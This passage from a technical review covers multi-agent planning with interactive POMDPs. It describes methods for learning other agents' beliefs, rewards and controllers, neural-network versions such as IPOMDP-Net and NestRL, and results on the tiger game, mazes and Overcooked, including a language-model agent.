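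On the largest map, each agent has 818 policies, so 49 other agents have about 10¹⁴³ combinations of policies. Zhu and Lin keep a separate belief about each agent, which takes about 40,000 numbers in total. Counting how many agents take each action would not help here, because two agents that both move left do so from different squares and may block different routes.

The table gives average path lengths against a mixture of opponents who mostly head for their own goals. Lower numbers are better, and a collision counts as the longest path allowed, which ranges from 32 steps on the smallest map to 256 on the largest:

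| Agents | Exhaustive tree search | Monte Carlo tree search | Safety rule | Ignoring the other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.74 | 5.47 | 4.95 | 7.25 |
| 4 | 8.26 | 11.71 | 8.44 | 13.40 |
| 20 | not feasible | 56.04 | 35.52 | 88.45 |
| 50 | not feasible | 119.26 | 74.60 | 182.01 |

Under the safety rule, agent i uses no beliefs about other agents' goals. It rejects every move that could cause a collision on the next step, then takes the best remaining step towards its own goal. If a nearby agent has stood still for long enough, i treats it as an obstacle and goes around it. Careful search did slightly better with two or four agents, but the rule did much better with 20 or 50, where the search could examine only a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

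The rule suits this problem because only agents close to i can hit it on the next step. The rule therefore exploits a simple form of context-specific independence without modelling other agents. It would be less useful to a fire crew, which has to predict where others will go to join them. The rule's details also matter when every agent uses it. With 50 such agents, going around stationary neighbors raised the average path length from 77 to 209.

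## Learning the other agent's model

The planners described so far start with a set of possible frames for the other agent, j. Someone has to supply this set, and it may not include j's actual hearing or rewards. The subject agent, i, can instead learn a model of j from experience. How much i can learn depends on what j's behavior reveals.

### Sampling whole decision problems

The interactive particle filter assumes that i knows j's frame, so its particles differ only in the physical state and j's belief. *Learning Others' Intentional Models in Multi-Agent Settings Using Interactive POMDPs* (Han and Gmytrasiewicz, 2018) also includes j's transition, observation and reward functions in each particle. Agent i must still know which actions and observations are available to j, and how j adds up rewards over time.

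In the two-player tiger game, each particle contains eight guesses about j: one for its belief, two for how it thinks the tiger moves, two for the accuracy of its hearing and three for its rewards. The filter solves the resulting POMDP to predict j's action, then weights the particle by how well the prediction fits what i hears. If a particle's guesses imply that j opened a door, the particle loses weight when i hears no creak.

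Eight unknown numbers are a lot for a particle filter to learn. Han and Gmytrasiewicz used 2,000 particles, but an evenly spaced grid of 2,000 points would have fewer than three values for each number. Ordinary resampling only copies existing particles, so they added a step that redraws each number from a normal distribution centred on its current value.

They first tested the method on a player who waits for three growls in a row from the same side. At the start, agent i considered all probabilities between 0 and 1 equally likely, and all rewards between −200 and 200. These were the average estimates after 50 turns:

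| | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Agent j's initial belief in "left" | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| Chance that the tiger stays put when j listens | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy of j's hearing when it listens | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Reward for listening | −1 | −0.95 |
| Reward for opening the tiger's door | −100 | −99.23 |
| Reward for opening the prize door | 10 | 10.09 |

The figure of 0.67 is what j would expect if the other player chose among its three actions at random. The other two numbers, which apply when j opens a door, were also within 0.01 of their true values.

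Han and Gmytrasiewicz also tested a player who alternates between listening and opening a door, and one who always listens. Agent i came to predict j's actions with significantly fewer errors than fictitious play in all three cases, and the no-information model did worst.

The workshop paper with these results covers only level 1. In a later conference version with the same title, Han and Gmytrasiewicz also learn j's level of reasoning and again report better results than with subintentional models. According to the NIPS reviews (2018) of that version, the experiments used the tiger game and a drone problem and compared against fictitious play. One reviewer noted the long running times at level 2 and asked why one shouldn't just use a subintentional model for larger problems. Fictitious play is also a weak baseline, because it cannot represent a player whose actions depend on what it has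 heard.

### Different models with the same behavior

The reward estimates in the table are more precise than j's behavior can justify. If j's rewards were −0.5, −50 and 5 instead of −1, −100 and 10, j would make exactly the same choices. Adding 1 to all three rewards would not change its choices either. Only one number matters, the fraction

(listening − tiger) / (prize − tiger) = 99/110 = 0.9,

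which is also the belief above which a player with one turn left opens a door. Agent i initially considered the halved rewards just as likely as the true ones, and no observation could favor either set. Exact Bayesian inference would therefore have left the scale of the rewards uncertain. A particle filter can produce a falsely narrow estimate if copies of a few particles take over the sample, but this would not normally put the estimate so close to the truth. The prediction errors are therefore better evidence for the method than the recovered rewards.

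Beliefs and rewards can also compensate for each other. Consider two players who each plan one step ahead:

| | Player A | Player B |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the tiger is on the left | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Rewards if it is on the left (listen, open right, open left) | −1, 10, −100 | −1.6, 16, −160 |
| Rewards if it is on the right (listen, open right, open left) | −1, −100, 10 | −0.4, −40, 4 |
| Expected rewards (listen, open right, open left) | −1, −12, −78 | −1, −12, −78 |

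Player A thinks the tiger is more likely to be behind the left door, while player B cares more about what happens if it is. Both listen first. If the growl comes from the left, both open the right door, and if it comes from the right, both listen again. They will make the same choices after any series of growls, as long as the tiger does not move.

Players A and B act differently once a door has been opened and the tiger has moved to a random side. Both then have a belief of 0.5, but after one growl from the left, A listens again while B opens the right-hand door. Observing j in more varied situations can separate some models that look identical at first, though no amount of observation would reveal the scale of j's rewards.

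Simple behavior reveals less about the model behind it. Han and Gmytrasiewicz's third player always listens because listening earns it 10, the same reward as finding the prize. A deaf player with ordinary rewards would also listen forever. Agent i can predict either player without knowing which one it faces, but the predictions for the two would differ if someone restored the deaf player's hearing.

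Panella and Gmytrasiewicz (2017), in *Interactive POMDPs with finite-state models of other agents*, point out that agent i can distinguish two models of agent j only if they lead to different probabilities for i's observations. Agent i might therefore never discover j's true type, even with unlimited data.

### Learning a finite-state controller

Panella and Gmytrasiewicz learn a finite-state controller for j instead of estimating j's beliefs and rewards, and their approach does not assume that j is rational. In these controllers, j's choice of action can be random, but its action and observation together determine the next node.

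Agent i does not know how many nodes j's controller has. *Bayesian Learning of Other Agents' Finite Controllers for Interactive POMDPs* (Panella and Gmytrasiewicz, 2016) uses a prior that sets no upper limit on this number but favors reusing nodes. Suppose nine transitions have been assigned, five to node 1 and four to node 2. If the parameter α is 1, the next transition leads to node 1 with probability 5/10, to node 2 with probability 4/10 and to a new node with probability 1/10. A larger α makes new nodes more likely.

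The learning algorithm starts with a guess at j's controller and repeatedly revises it. In each round, it uses the current controller to sample a history of physical states, j's actions and j's observations that fits what i observed. It then uses that history to redirect a transition, and occasionally tries splitting a node or merging two. Panella and Gmytrasiewicz ran 5,000 rounds and kept 25 controllers from the second half. Agent i then used Monte Carlo tree search to plan with all 25 as possible models of j.

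In the first experiments, agent i could see agent j's actions and observations. In the tiger game, 64 steps were enough to learn j's behavior almost exactly, and the learned controllers had five nodes, like the true one. In a maze problem, j's true controller had 42 nodes. The learned controllers were smaller even when they behaved nearly identically to it, because j spent less than 1% of its time in more than half of the nodes.

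Agent i then had to learn from its own noisy observations. In the maze, knowing j's true controller would have earned i more reward than assuming j acts randomly, and learning from 256 observations gave i about 90% of that improvement. In all three test problems, including a drone pursuit, i earned more with the learned controllers than with a model based only on how often j takes each action. This is a fairer test of learning j's memory than a comparison with random actions, since both models use j's past behavior.

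More complex opponents require more data. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Learning of Other Agents' Policies in Interactive POMDPs*, Panella and Gmytrasiewicz (2015) varied the accuracy of j's hearing in the tiger game. j's best controllers had three, five and seven nodes at accuracies of 96%, 85% and 70%, respectively. Agent i needed the longest observation period to do well against the seven-node controller.

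These experiments separated learning from planning, and j did not adapt to i. In the 2017 paper, i also learns while it plays, using only recent observations so that it can follow changes in j's behavior. When two agents learned about each other this way, they came to cooperate in an example where their goals were compatible. Panella and Gmytrasiewicz still assume that i knows how the environment works and how accurate j's observations are.

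### Putting an I-POMDP inside a neural network

*IPOMDP-Net* (Han and Gmytrasiewicz, 2019) learns the models from the rewards that agent i receives. It builds the steps of an I-POMDP planner into a neural network whose weights represent the transition, observation and reward functions. Training adjusts these weights to improve i's decisions.

The network has three modules. The first updates i's belief with a particle filter, in which each particle contains a physical state and a model of j. This module uses the second module to update j's level-0 belief, and a separately trained network to predict j's actions. The third module chooses i's action with QMDP, the approximation described earlier. Convolutional layers compute the sums in these calculations, and max-pooling layers pick the best action.

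During training, i sees its rewards and sometimes explores at random. During testing, it gets only observations. Han and Gmytrasiewicz compared the network with ADRQN, a recurrent network that learns a policy directly from past actions and observations. The table gives average rewards over 50 runs, including runs in which IPOMDP-net was given the true model:

| Problem | IPOMDP-net, true model | IPOMDP-net, learned | ADRQN, learned |
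|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 2.25 | 1.32 | 1.29 |
| Drone | 9.10 | 9.19 | 8.98 |
| Maze, 4 × 4 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Maze, 10 × 10 | −0.53 | −0.52 | −0.73 |
| Maze, 16 × 16 | −0.99 | −0.88 | −1.58 |

The two learning methods did about equally well on the tiger and drone problems, where they were tested in the same environment they had trained in. In the tiger game, both earned much less reward than the network with the true model. Both networks trained on 10 × 10 mazes, and IPOMDP-net's advantage was clearest in the largest mazes, which neither had trained on.

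The comparison does not show how much of this advantage came from modelling j. ADRQN has no built-in model of the maze either, so IPOMDP-net may have done better because it could plan a route. A planning network that treated j as noise would have been a more informative baseline.

The network also did not need an accurate model to perform well. The transition function it learned for updating beliefs was close to the true one, but the function it learned for planning was quite different. Han and Gmytrasiewicz explain that an incorrect model can compensate for QMDP's errors. Such a model may be useful for choosing i's actions even if it does not reliably describe the world or j.

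### Sparse interactions and larger maps

Zhang and Doshi find it unclear how IPOMDP-net passes training signals through its particle filter, since random resampling is not differentiable. Their network, sIPOMDPLite-net, avoids particles by using I-POMDP Lite. One module solves a nested MDP to predict j's actions, another updates i's belief about the physical state, and a third plans with a multi-agent form of QMDP.

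The "s" stands for sparse interactions, the assumption that the agents affect each other in only a few situations. An indicator χ(s, a) is 1 in those situations and 0 everywhere else. The transition function then becomes

T(s, a, s′) = (1 − χ) · tᵢ(sᵢ, aᵢ, s′ᵢ) · tⱼ(sⱼ, aⱼ, s′ⱼ) + χ · T_joint(s, a, s′)

where tᵢ and tⱼ describe how each agent moves when the other does not affect it. In the task described earlier, in which two robots look for gold, they interact only when one of them finds it, which moves both to random neighboring cells. On a 6 × 6 grid without obstacles, there are 36² = 1,296 joint positions, so a full transition table would have about 1.7 million entries for each joint action. Two single-robot tables have 2,592 entries between them.

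Zhang and Doshi give the network an indicator of where the robots interact, so it does not learn this itself. Such built-in knowledge was essential for learning. When they removed the single-robot models, success on the small grid fell from 85% to 6%.

The network learns by imitating an expert, in this case an I-POMDP Lite planner that has the true model. Zhang and Doshi generated one demonstration for each of 100,000 tasks on 6 × 6 grids and trained the network to choose the same actions. They then tested it on new grids, including larger ones, without further training:

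| Grid | Success: expert | Success: network | Collisions: expert | Collisions: network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 86% | 85% | 6% | 7% |
| 8 × 8 | 82% | 79% | 7% | 10% |
| 12 × 12 | 69% | 74% | 4% | 10% |

The network outperformed the expert on the largest grid because it moved more often, which also led to more collisions with obstacles. After further training on 10 × 10 and 12 × 12 grids, it succeeded in 80% to 95% of tasks on maps of four real buildings, compared with 82% to 94% for the expert. The network therefore transferred well to new layouts, but the experiments did not test it with a new kind of partner, since the other robot still followed the nested MDP policy that the network had learned to predict.

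### Training against partners who adapt

*NestRL* builds the levels of an I-POMDP into the training process instead of the network. The level-0 partners are scripts that each pursue one fixed goal. Level-1 agents learn to work with these scripts, and the level-2 agent then learns to work with the level-1 agents. The partners' policies stay frozen at each stage, so the learner cannot develop a private code with them.

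A recurrent network replaces the explicit belief update by condensing the history of i's observations and actions into a list of numbers. The policy uses this summary and the latest observation to choose an action. Because training rewards only good performance, the summary need not represent nested beliefs, and a designer cannot read from it the belief that i attributes to j.

The main test is a version of the cooking game Overcooked. Two players have to prepare one of three recipes without talking, and each recipe needs an ingredient from both sides of the kitchen. The researchers trained six kinds of network, either with the level-0 scripts or with adaptive level-1 partners, and tested them with new level-1 partners:

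| Network | What it learns about its partner | Success after training with scripts | Success after nested training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | Which training partner it has | 56% | 83% |
| Generalist | Nothing explicit | 53% | 87% |
| LIAM | The partner's observations and actions, within one episode | 50% | 70% |
| LIAMX | The same, with memory across episodes | 35% | 92% |
| LILI | How the previous episode unfolded | 44% | 68% |
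| NestRL's own | A summary of the history | 63% | 82% |

All six improved, and three of the older designs did better than NestRL's own, though PACE did so by only one percentage point. This suggests the choice of training partners mattered more than how the network represented them. In a grid game where two agents must collect fruit together, NestRL succeeded in 86% of episodes, compared with 58% for the best network trained only with scripts.

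Level-1 agents learned to wait and see which recipe a script was making, while the level-2 agent learned to choose first and did so in 80% of episodes. By contrast, agents that trained together while both were still learning succeeded every time with their training partners, but in only 19% of episodes with agents they had not trained with.

The new level-1 partners came from the same training procedure as the old ones, so a study with 25 people is a more independent test. Teams with the NestRL agent delivered a dish in 79.6% of episodes, compared with 52.0% for teams with PACE. The NestRL agent's success rate also rose over the five episodes of a round, while PACE's stayed flat.

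### A language model with the same partners

The researchers also tested a language-model agent on the cooking game. It used OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in ProAgent, a system that has the model predict its partner's intention before it plans. The model did not compute I-POMDP beliefs, but the framework supplied its partners, whose levels of reasoning the researchers knew.

Without any training on the game, the agent succeeded in every episode with level-0 scripts and in 89% of episodes with level-1 partners who could make all the recipes. It could simply choose a recipe and let its partner follow.

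In a harder version with six recipes, each partner could make only two, and the agent had to work out which. The language-model agent's success rate fell to 33%, compared with 77% for NestRL, which had trained with partners of this kind. NestRL often picked up one ingredient and held it to see how its partner reacted. If the partner could not use that ingredient, NestRL switched to a suitable one in 61% of cases, although only 21% of those episodes ended in success. The language-model agent learned about its partner more slowly, and its success rate rose from 16% in the first episode of a round to 46% in the fifth.
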